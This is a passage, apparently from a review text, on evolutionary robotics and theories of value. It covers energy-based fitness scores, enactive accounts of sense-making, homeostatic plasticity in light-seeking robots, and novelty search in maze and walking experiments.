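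The robot that Floreano and Mondada analysed came from the last of 240 generations of 100 robots. (Floreano and Keller's later account gives 200 generations.) It usually crossed the arena in long, nearly straight lines, turned at the walls three or four times, and then headed for the patch. It arrived with a tenth of a charge left, enough for only five more steps, or less than two seconds.

Timing alone could have produced this pattern, so the experimenters started the robot from the same four places with different battery charges. It avoided the patch with a full battery and drove straight there with 12% left, so its behaviour clearly depended on the battery level, which was one of its network's 12 inputs. When the experimenters switched off the lamps, the robot still moved around and turned at the walls, but it spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle of the arena, apparently looking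 for the light.

One of the network's five hidden neurons seems to have been especially important for this. Floreano and colleagues later wrote that its activity depended on the robot's position and heading but not on its charge. The original measurements only partly support this. When the experimenters placed the robot at fixed points, the neuron's activity was much the same at high and low charge. But when the robot drove freely, the neuron's activity stayed low most of the time, then rose steadily once the battery was low, until the robot reached the patch.

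From a few starting positions, the robot missed the charging patch on its first attempt, usually by millimetres. A second run with different initial weights reached a similar performance in 150 generations, but a run with small obstacles in the arena never produced regular recharging. Adding the obstacles only after the robots had learned to find the charger helped a little, but after almost 1,000 hours the best robot could reach it from only very few starting positions.

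Floreano and Mondada describe their fitness measure as a general survival criterion that the robot's surroundings turn into specific demands. They regard finding the charger and returning on time as sub-goals that the robot created for itself. This fairly describes how the homing evolved, but the score rewarded fast movement away from walls. Survival mattered only because a robot with an empty battery could not earn more points.

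They also suggest dropping the fitness function and copying the robots that live longest. In the same arena, that would probably have produced a much duller robot. A robot parked on the charging patch never runs out of charge, so it would live for the maximum 150 steps and get a perfect score for mean battery charge. Floreano and Mondada introduced the 150-step limit partly because robots that stayed on the patch would otherwise have lived forever. The robots left the patch because the fitness function rewarded speed, which had nothing to do with upkeep.

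### Barandiaran's case for scoring energy

Barandiaran's master's thesis, *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems* (University of Sussex, 2004, supervised by Di Paolo), used energy itself as the fitness score. Barandiaran complained that almost everyone in the field was evolving particular behaviours and had lost sight of Ashby's question of how an agent keeps itself going.

Barandiaran's argument rests on his view that a process has a function if it now helps keep the system that contains it in existence. He rejects a standard account that explains function by history, on which hearts are for pumping because animals whose hearts pumped left more descendants. He objects that an animal has no access to this history, so the history can't explain how the animal works now. The historical account also has trouble with new abilities. Di Paolo had evolved a simulated light-seeker that could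 recover after the experimenter inverted its visual field, which had never happened to its ancestors. On the historical account, this recovery has no function, because nothing had selected for it.

He divides self-maintenance into two tasks. A living thing has to build and repair its own components, and it has to control the matter and energy that pass between it and its surroundings. In *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy*, a conference paper from the same year, Barandiaran calls success at the first task "constructive closure" and success at the second "interactive closure". Breathing and looking for food are examples of interactive closure. Despite its name, interactive closure can be measured with a bodily criterion. Barandiaran tests for it using the agent's energy level, and the score does not include distance to food or success with a partner.

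He recommends scoring energy in studies of how adaptive behaviour arises, because it leaves evolution free to find the strategy. He argues that in a world where an agent can sustain itself in many ways, scoring one particular behaviour could prevent evolution from finding the others. He does not expect every experiment to score energy. For example, it has no benefit in testing whether a certain kind of network can combine reflexes with learning.

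### The simulated foragers

Barandiaran's simulated agent lived on an endless plane with two food sources, A and B, one nourishing and the other poisonous. Both lay between 20 and 27 body widths away, one on each side of the agent's heading. When a source ran out, both disappeared and a new pair appeared at a similar distance, sometimes with A and B swapped. The agent therefore could not stay beside one food source indefinitely, whereas a robot could stay on Floreano and Mondada's charger.

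The energy e started at 100, which was also its maximum. Put together, his rules for how it changed are

de/dt = −1 + 5q − 0.15p

where time runs in units of five simulation steps. The terms are:

- −1 is the cost of staying alive.
- q is 1 while the agent is on good food, −1 while it is on poison, and 0 elsewhere.
- p runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agent's neurons are, on average, outside their normal range of activity.

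The fitness function was the integral of e(t)/e₀ over each trial, with e₀ = 100, averaged over four trials. This is the mean battery charge formula without the division by T. Food A was good at the start of two trials and food B at the start of the other two, so an agent born with a fixed preference for A would eat well in half of its trials and poison itself in the other half.

The agent had two smell-like sensors for each food and a taste sensor that gave 1 on good food and −1 on poison. These numbers had no built-in meaning, and evolution could have connected them either way. The agent had no sensor for its energy, so unlike the Khepera, it couldn't act differently when it was running low unless it kept some trace of its recent meals.

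Barandiaran wanted to test homeostatic plasticity, a mechanism in which the connections into a neuron stay the same while its activity is within a normal range and start changing when it leaves that range. He thought this could serve as a general-purpose value system. An important event, such as a bad meal, would push some neurons out of range, and their connections would change until the network settled into a new pattern of behaviour. The 0.15p term reduced the agent's energy when neurons were unsettled, to encourage networks that settled.

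The first experiment used networks of 10 neurons and ran for 3,000 generations. One food stayed poisonous for the whole trial. All the connections that could change started at zero, so the agent had to build much of its network during its life.

The evolved agent always went to food A first. If A was good, the agent kept choosing it. If A was poisonous, the agent was confused for about 1,000 steps and then came to prefer B, although it fed less well than when A was good. The connection strengths followed the same course in both conditions until the first meal, then diverged.

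To check that these connections held the preference, Barandiaran let an agent develop where A was good, then moved it, with its connections, to a world where A was poisonous. The agent kept returning to A, recoiling from the poison each time, until the food was gone. Its first meals had given it a lasting preference, though in tests of 25,000 steps the preference broke down after about 15,000, six times the length of the lives in which it had evolved.

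Cutting the taste signal to one of the motor neurons destroyed the adaptive behaviour in both conditions. Barandiaran therefore counts that neuron as a value system, although he had not built a separate module to serve as one. He defines a value system as a part of the agent that responds to events affecting an essential variable and then changes the rest of the controller so that the agent's behaviour keeps that variable within limits.

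The second experiment made the world less predictable by swapping the good food and the poison partway through each trial. The networks had eight neurons, and their connections started at inherited strengths instead of zero. After about 1,000 generations, the agents coped well with the swap, and Barandiaran reports that they could cope with any number of swaps.

The agents did this without learning. When Barandiaran switched off their plasticity, he found no significant change in behaviour or fitness. The agent approached whichever food was convenient, steering by the shadow its own body cast on its sensors. If the food was good, the taste signal set off a back-and-forth movement that kept the agent there until it had finished. If the food was poisonous, hardly anything changed in the network, and the agent passed through and headed for the other source. When Barandiaran made both foods poisonous,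 it travelled back and forth between them.

This agent kept its energy above zero in the tests Barandiaran shows, so it met his criterion for self-maintenance. But it never learned which food was bad, and would return to the poison soon after leaving it. Barandiaran treats the taste of good food as a value signal here too, because it makes the agent stop wandering in the right place.

### What happens at zero energy

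Barandiaran sets the limit of viability at zero energy, and an agent that crosses it is dead by Ashby's definition. He doesn't say in the thesis that the program ended a trial at this point, and his fitness plots indicate that it didn't. The plotted scores never rise above 1, so he evidently divided them by the length of the trial. They fall to about −2 in the first experiment and −3.5 in the second.

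Average energy can be negative only if the program keeps counting energy below zero. An agent that never eats loses one unit per time unit, so its average relative energy over a trial of length T is 1 − T/200. For the two trial lengths the thesis mentions, 500 and 800 time units, this gives −1.5 and −3. With the maximum energy deduction for unsettled neurons, the averages are about −1.9 and −3.6. The worst scores in the plots are therefore close to those of starving agents that continue to the end of the trial. If the agents had died when their energy reached zero, their scores would have been small but positive.

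Agents whose energy fell below zero thus appear to have gone on living with lower scores. This probably made evolution easier, since an agent that found its first meal late could still benefit from it. But it also means that the score doesn't measure survival. Suppose one agent's energy stays at 40 throughout a trial, while another's is 100 for nine-tenths of the trial and −50 for the rest. The second agent scores 0.85 and the first only 0.4, even though by Ashby's standard the second died and the first survived.

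### Tuning the world

Barandiaran writes that a fitness function of this kind is easy to design but difficult to use, because the experimenter has to balance the food, the distances and the rate of energy loss. No adaptive behaviour evolved when the world was too harsh, and when it was too easy, simple reactive agents did well enough that there was little pressure for anything better.

The energy penalty for unsettled neurons caused similar trouble. When he set it high, evolution stalled because the agents stood still to keep their neurons quiet, and when he set it low, the neurons showed no significant tendency to stay in range. The value he used, at most 0.15 units of energy per time unit, was small compared with the 5 units that a meal provided. He suspected afterwards that it had been too low to keep the first agent's preference stable. His plasticity rule also tended to push connections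 to their maximum or minimum strength and leave them there, which made it almost impossible for an agent to change its preference a second time.

Many of Barandiaran's runs produced agents in which plasticity played no significant part, probably because eating poison did them little harm. In one recorded stretch of the second experiment, the agent crossed the poison in about 10 steps, or two time units. It lost 6 units of energy per time unit, or 12 in total. On good food it gained 4 units per time unit, so it could recover in three time units. Remembering which food was bad would therefore have saved it very little energy. If poison had drained 50 units per time unit instead of 5, the same mistake would have used up an entire store, and memory would have been much more useful. Barandiaran suggests changing the world so that approaching both foods is no longer a good strategy.

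### How much the experimenter still decides

Scoring energy removes some of the experimenter's assumptions. Barandiaran didn't specify which food his agents should prefer, or that they should stay on good food and leave poison, and his two experiments produced quite different strategies. His score has only one component, which makes it about as implicit as a score can be in Floreano and Urzelai's fitness space.

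However, the experimenter chose all three terms of the energy equation behind that component. The last term subtracts energy when neurons are unsettled, which rewards the mechanism that Barandiaran wanted to find. If he had put this term directly into the fitness function, it would have counted as a guess about the solution. Putting it into the agent's metabolism has much the same effect on selection and is harder to notice.

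The other numbers also determine what can evolve. If food provides 5 units and upkeep uses 1, an agent that avoids poison has to spend at least a fifth of its time eating. If food provided 1.25 units, the agent would have to spend at least four-fifths of its time eating, and the long trips between meals would probably make survival impossible. Animals also face such constraints from their environment, but in a simulation the experimenter can change them until interesting behaviour appears, as Barandiaran did.

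*Toward Energy Autonomy in Heterogeneous Modular Plant-Inspired Robots through Artificial Evolution* (2017) shows the effect of one such number in simulated robots built from solar panels, motors and connecting blocks, with a base fixed to the ground. The score was the light the panels absorbed in five seconds, minus a penalty for using the motors. In one set of runs, the light moved in an arc like the winter sun. The researchers tried motor penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8, with 12 runs at each.

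With the highest penalty for movement, the evolved robots moved their panels significantly less than with no penalty, whether they could have one panel, two or five. Robots limited to one panel moved it more than robots with five moved theirs. Even without a penalty, some runs produced little movement. The robots had no light sensors, so those that followed the light used a fixed pattern of movement that happened to suit its path. The researchers call the penalty arbitrary, and they chose values that affected the outcome, so whether a robot evolved to follow the light depended partly on how they had decided to weigh movement against light.

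A deeper objection is that none of these agents needs energy the way an animal does, since an animal's body breaks down without food. Barandiaran knows this and uses essential variables as a stand-in for metabolism in his models. He also cites researchers who think a robot would have to build itself to be truly autonomous. But he argues for energy-based fitness on the grounds that failure threatens the system's existence, and in his simulation failure apparently only lowered the score. The Khepera's trials did end when its simulated battery ran out, but the robot's actual power came through a cable from the ceiling.

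Barandiaran also did not test his claim that scoring upkeep leads to richer behaviour than scoring a task, because he did not evolve the same agents under a task-based score. His world contained two foods and one essential variable, which left little room for the new ways of living that he thought other scores would miss. He expected the difference to show mainly in more complex simulations.

Measurements from real hardware could replace at least some of the arbitrary numbers. The designers of the plant-like robots built physical versions of their modules and suggest measuring how much power the motors use and how much the panels collect, then using those figures in the simulation. The energy needed for movement would then be based on real motors instead of the experimenter's choice. The designers had not yet tested whether such a robot could keep itself powered for long.

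## The view that value arises in the agent's dealings with its world

Barandiaran's foragers needed energy only because he chose to score them on it, whereas an animal without food dies. *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* (Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher, 2007) builds a theory of value on this difference.

Their theory belongs to the enactive approach to the mind, which takes its name and main ideas from *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Enactive researchers hold that things have meaning for an organism because of what it needs and does, and that the organism helps create this meaning by acting. They reject the idea that it takes in neutral information and then interprets it. Di Paolo and colleagues call this creation of meaning sense-making and treat value as one aspect of it. They ask what must be true of a system before anything can be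 good or bad for it, but they don't propose a fitness function. Most evolved robots fall well short of meeting the conditions they describe.

### A definition of value

On this theory, a situation has value to the extent that it affects the viability of a certain kind of process. The process must sustain itself, be precarious and generate an identity. The least controversial example is the life of a cell, such as a bacterium:

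- A bacterium sustains itself because its chemical reactions build its membrane and enzymes, which keep the reactions going. It needs supplies from outside, but each process inside it also depends on other processes inside it.
- It is precarious because it falls apart if this activity stops. A stone, by contrast, lasts without doing anything.
- It generates an identity because the activity separates the cell from its surroundings and keeps it going as one thing while its molecules come and go. No observer has to decide where the bacterium ends.
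- Its viability is its ability to carry on like this. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it helps, and poison is bad because it does the opposite.

Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana had named this continual self-production autopoiesis in the 1970s. Ashby's essential variables also mark the limits of survival. The enactive definition adds that those limits matter to the animal itself because it exists only as long as its self-production continues.

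This definition doesn't fit neatly under either bodily or interactive criteria. Its standard is the organism's survival, which sounds bodily, but it assigns value to situations, which include the organism's surroundings. Sugar would have no value in a world without organisms. A score for battery charge leaves out the surroundings, while a score for distance to food leaves out why food matters.

Something can be good for an organism without the organism registering it. Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) therefore adds a requirement for sense-making, called adaptivity. An adaptive cell detects at least some of the changes that are bringing it closer to the limit of viability and counteracts them, whereas a merely robust cell might survive a disturbance without doing either. Sulphur bacteria in marine sediments adapt by changing their internal organisation when there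 is no oxygen. Bacteria that swim towards sugar change their situation instead, and Di Paolo and colleagues count this as the most basic form of agency.

### The mutant that prefers poison

Di Paolo and colleagues contrast their theory with the view that evolution builds values into animals. On that view, an animal inherits fixed values, such as "food is good", because they helped its ancestors survive. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and coworkers proposed a version in which the embryo develops neural modules, called value systems, that later guide learning. One such module might produce a reward signal whenever the animal's hand nears something it is reaching for.

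The main argument against built-in values is a thought experiment. Suppose that one mechanism alone determines an organism's values, and that its genes set this mechanism to rate food as good. A mutation could then make it rate poison as good, and poison would really be good for the mutant, even while killing it. Di Paolo and colleagues find this absurd. They argue that a mutation could make poison good only by changing the organism so that it thrived on the substance, which would then be its food.

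The argument works if "value" means what is good for the organism, since no module can make a poison nourishing. But the word can also mean what the organism seeks out and learns to return to, and in that sense the mutant dies because it values poison.

People who believe in built-in values can accept both of these statements. Di Paolo and colleagues describe the built-in view as the view that inherited mechanisms predict, from the experience of ancestors, how an encounter will affect the metabolism. Such predictions can be wrong, and the mutant's is badly wrong. The thought experiment therefore shows that a built-in value can be mistaken, and that the standard for judging it must lie outside the mechanism. It doesn't settle whether evolution can build in values that guide behaviour.

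A bacterium will swim towards saccharin as it would towards sugar, and Di Paolo and colleagues say that it has assigned significance to the sweetener, although saccharin doesn't feed it. If an inherited response can give significance to something useless, a mutated response can presumably give significance to something harmful.

The same could happen to Barandiaran's forager. If a mutation reversed the connections from its taste sensor, the forager would stop and feed on poison, and so lose energy.

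Changes in the body itself are a bigger problem for fixed criteria. A patient who takes increasing doses of a drug may come to tolerate an amount that would kill most people, and may eventually need it to survive. The drug's value for the patient has reversed because the whole metabolism has changed, and an inherited rule that classed it as poison would now be wrong.

Di Paolo and colleagues also cite experiments from 1969 in which Paul Bach-y-Rita's group turned camera images into patterns of touch on the skin, and blind people learned to perceive visually through them. People can't have evolved to know what those touches meant, but they could have evolved more general values, such as avoiding collisions, and learned to interpret the touches.

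They also argue that a value module's signal may indicate success only while the animal behaves in a certain way, so learning that changes the behaviour can also change what the signal indicates. They call this semantic drift. Unlike the poison argument, this one leads to a prediction that experiments can test.

### Values that metabolism does not explain

Di Paolo and colleagues think value can have sources other than metabolism. If it couldn't, no robot could have values. They begin with conflicts within a single person. An immune system may attack its own body, or someone may take an overdose in order to die while their body keeps working to survive. It is difficult to describe such conflicts on a single scale of better or worse for survival.

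Di Paolo and colleagues use the more ordinary example of smoking against the philosopher Andreas Weber, whom they read as tracing all value to metabolism. Metabolism may explain how addiction works, but it doesn't follow that smoking is about survival in the way breathing is.

The definition allows for other sources of value because it covers any self-sustaining, precarious process that generates an identity. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, considers whether habits could qualify. Smoking maintains the craving that leads to more smoking, and the habit tends to weaken if the smoker stops. If habits do qualify, running out of cigarettes is bad for the habit even though it benefits the smoker's lungs.

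Social encounters may also qualify. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that the rhythm and coordination of an interaction can become a pattern in its own right, which then influences the people who produce it. A conversation, for instance, lasts as long as each reply prompts another, and it ends if one person walks off, even though neither person's metabolism has suffered. A partner can therefore have value that cannot be detected by measuring either person's bodily state. Experimenters have looked for something similar in pairs of simulated agents.

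It is hard to stop the definition of value from covering too much. A candle flame melts wax, which rises up the wick, vaporises and feeds the flame. The flame sustains itself, goes out easily and keeps a recognisable shape while its matter changes. Yet few people would say that a draught is bad for it in the way that poison is bad for a bacterium. One could try to exclude flames by requiring a richer network of processes, or by requiring adaptivity, since a flame does nothing to counteract a draught. But adaptivity is required for registering value and isn't part of the definition.

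Di Paolo and colleagues leave open whether a process independent of any living thing could generate value, and for whom. They also don't explain how a smoker's several sources of value combine into one self.

Some theorists would object much earlier in the argument, to the claim that anything is good for a bacterium. Maturana and Varela originally presented autopoiesis as a theory that did not need purposes. *Living systems* compares Maturana's approach with the enactive one and finds that they differ on whether scientists should describe organisms in terms of purpose and valuing, as they no longer do for most of nature. If they shouldn't, a biologist can still explain why the bacterium swims towards sugar and what happens if it fails, but "good for the bacterium" is only a convenient summary of those facts.

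### What could qualify in a robot

Floreano and Mondada's Khepera, which evolved to return to its charger, meets none of the conditions in the definition. Its wheels and circuits don't depend on the simulated battery, and nothing the robot does maintains them. If it fails to recharge, the same robot starts the next trial intact. Its identity comes from its makers, who decided which parts it would consist of.

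In *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, Froese and Di Paolo (2008) discuss a more general version of this criticism from Alvaro Moreno's group in San Sebastián. Living systems consist of chemically active parts, which can combine to produce new kinds of activity. Robots and simulations consist of inert parts, so a designer always has to supply more of the organisation than the system can produce for itself. Moreno's group concludes that only complex chemistry can produce the kind of autonomy living things have.

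Froese and Di Paolo accept this for metabolism but see another possibility in the nervous system. The body builds and maintains the brain but interferes little with its moment-to-moment activity. Patterns of neural activity might therefore sustain themselves in their own right, together with the behaviour they produce. A robot can have such patterns even though it has no metabolism.

The evolutionary method creates a further difficulty. An organism's identity is supposed to come from its own activity, but an evolutionary algorithm can only score and copy individuals that the experimenter has already defined. Froese and Di Paolo suggest that experimenters stop calling the thing they evolve an agent, and instead evolve a medium with suitable starting conditions and check whether a self-sustaining system forms in it. They tried this in a model and concluded that it didn't meet all the requirements.

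### The robot with swapped sensors

Di Paolo and colleagues offer an older, simpler experiment as a first step towards a model of sense-making. It uses the light-seeker that Barandiaran used to argue against historical accounts of function, whose design comes from Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). The experiment imitates a 1962 psychological study in which a person gradually adapted to spectacles that distorted the visual field.

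Di Paolo's simulated robot has a light sensor on each side and a network of continuous-time neurons. The network has homeostatic plasticity, as Barandiaran's foragers did, so a neuron's connections change only when its activity leaves its normal range. Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010), in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, followed Di Paolo's design closely, and give one of the rules for changing a connection as

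Δw = δ · η · p · zⱼ · zᵢ

Here Δw is the change in the connection's strength, and zⱼ and zᵢ are the outputs of the neurons that send and receive the signal. Evolution sets η, the rate of change, which can be negative. The factor δ keeps the strength between −8 and 8. The important term is p, which is zero while the receiving neuron is within its normal range and positive or negative outside it. Two other rules compare a neuron's output with a threshold, and a fourth leaves the connection fixed. Evolution chooses one of the four rules for each connection, and none of them includes a term for light.

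Di Paolo selected robots for approaching a long series of lamps and for keeping their neurons in range. The robots evolved only with normal sensors. He then swapped the left and right sensors, so that a robot that would have turned towards a lamp now turned away from it.

The robots lost their ability to seek light. In most cases this failure pushed neurons out of range, and their connections began to change. After long periods of failure, the robots adapted and approached the lamps again. They also eventually adapted to drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors. Di Paolo called the results promising but preliminary, and listed several questions the model left unanswered.

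The qualification "in most cases" matters because if a robot's neurons stay in range while it drives away from the lamp, nothing in the rules will change its connections. Such a robot has failed by the experimenter's standard but not by its own. The neurons could also stabilize in a robot that had found a steady way of avoiding light. Recovery depends on a link between stable neurons and light-seeking, and selection created that link only for robots with normal sensors.

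Di Paolo and colleagues regard the network's tendency to keep itself stable as a minimal case of a self-sustained identity. Because evolution has tied stability to light-seeking, they say, light has positive value for the robot. Losing the light disturbs the network, which reorganises until the sensors' signals again lead the robot to the lamp. They argue that this value depends on the network, the body and the lamp together, so it can't be located in the rules for changing the network's connections.

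This is good evidence that a robot can recover a preference without a separate module that judges its behaviour. It is weaker evidence against the view that evolution builds in values, because evolution supplied both the rules and the link between stability and light. The robot still inherits a disposition to reorganise until light-seeking returns, even if that disposition isn't located in one place.

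The robot also meets the enactive definition only in part. Its current pattern of connections is precarious, since it lasts while neural activity stays within range and starts to break up when activity leaves that range, but the neurons themselves continue to exist either way. The pattern is therefore more like a habit than an organism. Froese and Di Paolo consider models of this type an important first step, but say the models fall short because the experimenter still specifies what counts as the agent.

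Santos and colleagues later studied what happens inside such a robot. Their robot had only three neurons, and its sensors switched between normal and swapped every 250 seconds for 15,000 seconds. Unlike Di Paolo, they swapped the sensors during evolution too. They assumed that an unfamiliar arrangement of the sensors should make the neurons unstable, and designed the score to reward this. In the first half of each trial, a robot with swapped sensors scored more if it failed to reach the lamp and its neurons left their range. In the second half, it scored more if it reached the lamp and its neurons stayed stable.

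In 10,000 test runs of the best robot, light-seeking with swapped sensors improved steadily during the first 10,000 seconds. Stability improved mostly in the second half, because the neurons had to move a long way before they re-entered their range. Eventually the robot reached the lamp with either sensor arrangement and no longer had to become unstable to switch between them.

Learning to cope with swapped sensors had also changed the network's activity with normal sensors, although the robot still approached the lamp. Its preference for light therefore didn't depend on one particular pattern of neural activity, which supports Di Paolo and colleagues' view that value doesn't have a fixed location. But these robots are not further evidence that a network can recover from a change its ancestors never encountered, because by the end the score required light-seeking under both arrangements.

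### Bad states and better ones

A critic can accept that staying viable matters to an organism and still doubt that viability explains everything the organism values. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, argues that the enactive definition can only mark states as bad. It rules against threats to the organism's survival but does not distinguish among the many states in which the organism survives. Barrett doubts that a theory based on persistence can explain enjoyment, creativity or growth.

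The problem goes back to *The Embodied Mind*, which rejected the idea that organisms evolve towards an optimal design and kept only the requirement that they remain viable. A later paper by Weber and Varela treated self-maintenance as a kind of self-affirmation, which sounds more positive, but Barrett finds it unclear whether they had gone beyond avoiding death. Positive goals could be added, but Barrett thinks they seem to conflict with the enactive principle that an autonomous system sets its own norms.

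Barrett thinks adaptivity doesn't remove the difficulty, because an adaptive system acts to restore its viability and never aims at a new or better version of itself. If it ends up better organised after a disturbance, it does so by luck.

The robot with swapped sensors is an almost literal example of the objection. Inside the normal range, p is zero and nothing changes. If one robot drives straight to the lamp and another takes a long detour, the rules change nothing in either robot as long as both keep their neurons in range. The experimenter's score ranks them, because selection needs some robots to do better than others. Any preference for doing well that the robot has inherited, beyond not becoming unstable, comes from that external ranking.

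The definition allows a partial reply. It refers to the extent to which a situation affects viability, so value can come in degrees. A well-fed animal can survive a longer shortage than a hungry one, so being well fed is better even though both are alive. Adaptive organisms can also respond to a dangerous trend before they reach the limit of viability. But "better" here means only a wider margin of safety, and it's hard to see how that could account for the pleasure of playing a piece of music well.

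Another reply is that a person has many sources of value besides metabolism. A habit of playing music, for example, could make practice good and interruptions bad. Barrett acknowledges that multiple selves enrich the theory, but points out that each still values only its own persistence, and the habit would persist just as well if the musician played the same piece badly every day.

### Who sets the standard

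*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standard it uses comes from the agent or from someone else.

A thermostat-like controller can evaluate itself in a limited way by measuring how far it is from a target at each moment. A reinforcement learner can do more, because it can take account of consequences that come much later. It might learn that moving away from a lamp was worthwhile because the detour led around a wall. In both cases, a designer supplies the standard, as a target or a reward function.

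Applying the same questions to evolved robots and a bacterium gives the following comparison.

| System | Can it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where does the standard come from? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light-seeker with fixed connections | No, only the evolutionary program receives the score | The experimenter |
| Reinforcement learner | Yes, including delayed effects | The designer's reward function |
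| Di Paolo's robot with swapped sensors | Indirectly, when failure pushes neurons out of range | The experimenter's choice of range and fitness score |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes, in a minimal way | Its own metabolism, on the enactive view |

Rafiee and Sutton discuss several attempts to make the standard less dependent on a designer. Some agents reward themselves for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings, and others form new goals from their experience. These methods give the agent more influence over what it pursues, but a designer has still decided that better prediction is worth rewarding. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no existing method achieves autonomy in the full enactive sense, where the standard arises from the agent's own organisation.

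They also don't know what self-maintenance should mean for an artificial agent, and suggest battery state, intact hardware or learned competence as possibilities. Barandiaran's foragers correspond roughly to battery state and Di Paolo's robot to learned competence, although the experimenter chose the limits in both. Intact hardware would come closest to what is at stake for an organism if damage could permanently stop the robot from working. But a robot that avoids damage only preserves parts that someone else made, whereas a bacterium's activity also rebuilds the parts that carry it out.

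## The view that evolution should run without a stated goal

Someone who designs a score decides in advance what counts as doing well, whether the score measures a task, a battery or a robot's nearness to a lamp. Some researchers think that any such decision narrows what can evolve. Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, ask whether setting an objective has a hidden drawback. One alternative is to reward robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. Another is to have no score and let controllers spread by surviving and reproducing.

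### Why a goal can mislead

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate the problem with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, they first have to push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. If selection rewarded people for how far out their fingers were, it would eliminate everyone who pushed inward.

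Lehman and Stanley call these intermediate steps "stepping stones" and call a score "deceptive" if following it leads to a dead end. They expect deception to get worse as goals become more ambitious.

Lehman and Stanley also cite biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould, who doubt that selection explains why some organisms became so complex. Gould argued that life began about as simple as it could be, so random drift could lead only towards greater complexity. Strong selection may even hinder the growth of complexity, because it removes organisms that are temporarily worse off. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that this view is controversial, and that there is no evidence that natural evolution explicitly searches for novelty.

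### How novelty search works

Their alternative, novelty search, keeps the usual evolutionary cycle but replaces the fitness score:

1. The experimenter chooses a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises what a robot did in its trial. In a maze, it might be the position where the robot ended up.
2. After each trial, the program compares the robot's descriptor with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared.
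3. The program finds the k most similar robots and averages their distances from the new one. This gives the novelty score ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ), where x is the new robot's behaviour and μᵢ is that of its i-th nearest neighbour.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the robot's descriptor enters the archive.
5. The program copies the robots with the highest novelty scores.

Suppose k is 3, and many robots have already stopped in a dead end close to the goal. Another robot that stops there might have neighbours 1, 1 and 4 cm away, which gives it a score of 2. A robot that stops in an empty corridor far from the goal, with neighbours 20, 30 and 40 cm away, scores 30. A score for closeness to the goal would favour the first robot, but novelty search favours the second until other robots fill the corridor.

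### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley compared the two kinds of score on a simulated robot that had to get through a maze in a fixed time. One score measured how close the robot finished to the goal, and the other how novel its final position was. They used the same algorithm with both scores, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. As a control, they also gave every robot a random score. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

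| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the closeness score needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, where a robot had to move well away from the goal before reaching it, the closeness score did no better than chance.

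The last row shows how much novelty search relied on the walls. With two walls removed, a robot could keep finding new places to stop by wandering outside, without learning anything about the maze. In the closed maze, the robots soon ran out of easy places to stop, so getting past the obstacles was one of the few ways left to do something new.

Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, its robots averaged 4.0 metres, compared with 2.9 for robots scored on distance. The best walked 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best distance-scored robot. More than 40% of the distance-scored runs got stuck with robots that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search rewarded falling over in new ways, and once it had used those up, a robot had to stay upright to do something new.

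These results are strong evidence that selecting for progress toward a reasonable-looking goal can prevent evolution from reaching it. They don't show that goals are generally harmful, and Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. Novelty search doesn't reward improvements to a solution it has already found, so they suggest using a goal-based score for the final refinements.

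### Someone chooses the descriptor

The experimenter no longer says which behaviour is best, but still has to decide which differences between behaviours count as novel. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the novelty measure has to fit the problem and that it introduces its own bias into the search. Final position was a good choice for a task that consisted of reaching a position. If they had described each robot by its average speed, selection would not have directly favoured robots that spread out through the maze.

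They tested several other descriptors in the hard maze. Recording 200 positions per trial instead of one made no significant difference. When they divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, the search still worked but was about three times slower. Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal was much worse, and just 11 of 40 runs succeeded. This descriptor treated a robot in a dead end as identical to one on a promising route at the same distance from the goal, so the search could overlook the promising one.

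The experimenters also built the goal into the robots' bodies. Besides six range sensors, each robot had four sensors that indicated the direction of the goal. Novelty search didn't reward the robots for using these four, but the experimenters had decided that this direction was worth sensing.

In *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) tried to make the descriptor depend less on the experimenter's intuition. In their method, the experimenter lists the things in the task, such as robots, walls and a charger, along with their changing properties. The program calculates the size and average state of each group, how spread out its members are, and how far apart the groups are. It records the average and final value of each feature, and adds the length of the trial.

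They tested this on three simulated tasks. In one, a group of robots had to gather at a gate before going through, because the gate closed 15 seconds after the first robot passed. In the others, robots shared a single charger or hunted prey in a group of three. Novelty search with either hand-made or derived descriptors reached higher fitness than selection on fitness alone. The hand-made descriptors did slightly better than the derived ones in the gate and charger tasks, but the best robots looked much the same.

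This removes some of the guesswork, but the experimenter still describes the task. In the gate experiment, the description included whether the gate was closing, which was the feature most closely related to fitness. An experimenter who didn't understand the task might have left it out. The experiment also had a stated goal, because Gomes and colleagues selected robots for both fitness and novelty. The better version of their method also gave more weight to features that carried information about fitness.

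### Selection by survival and reproduction

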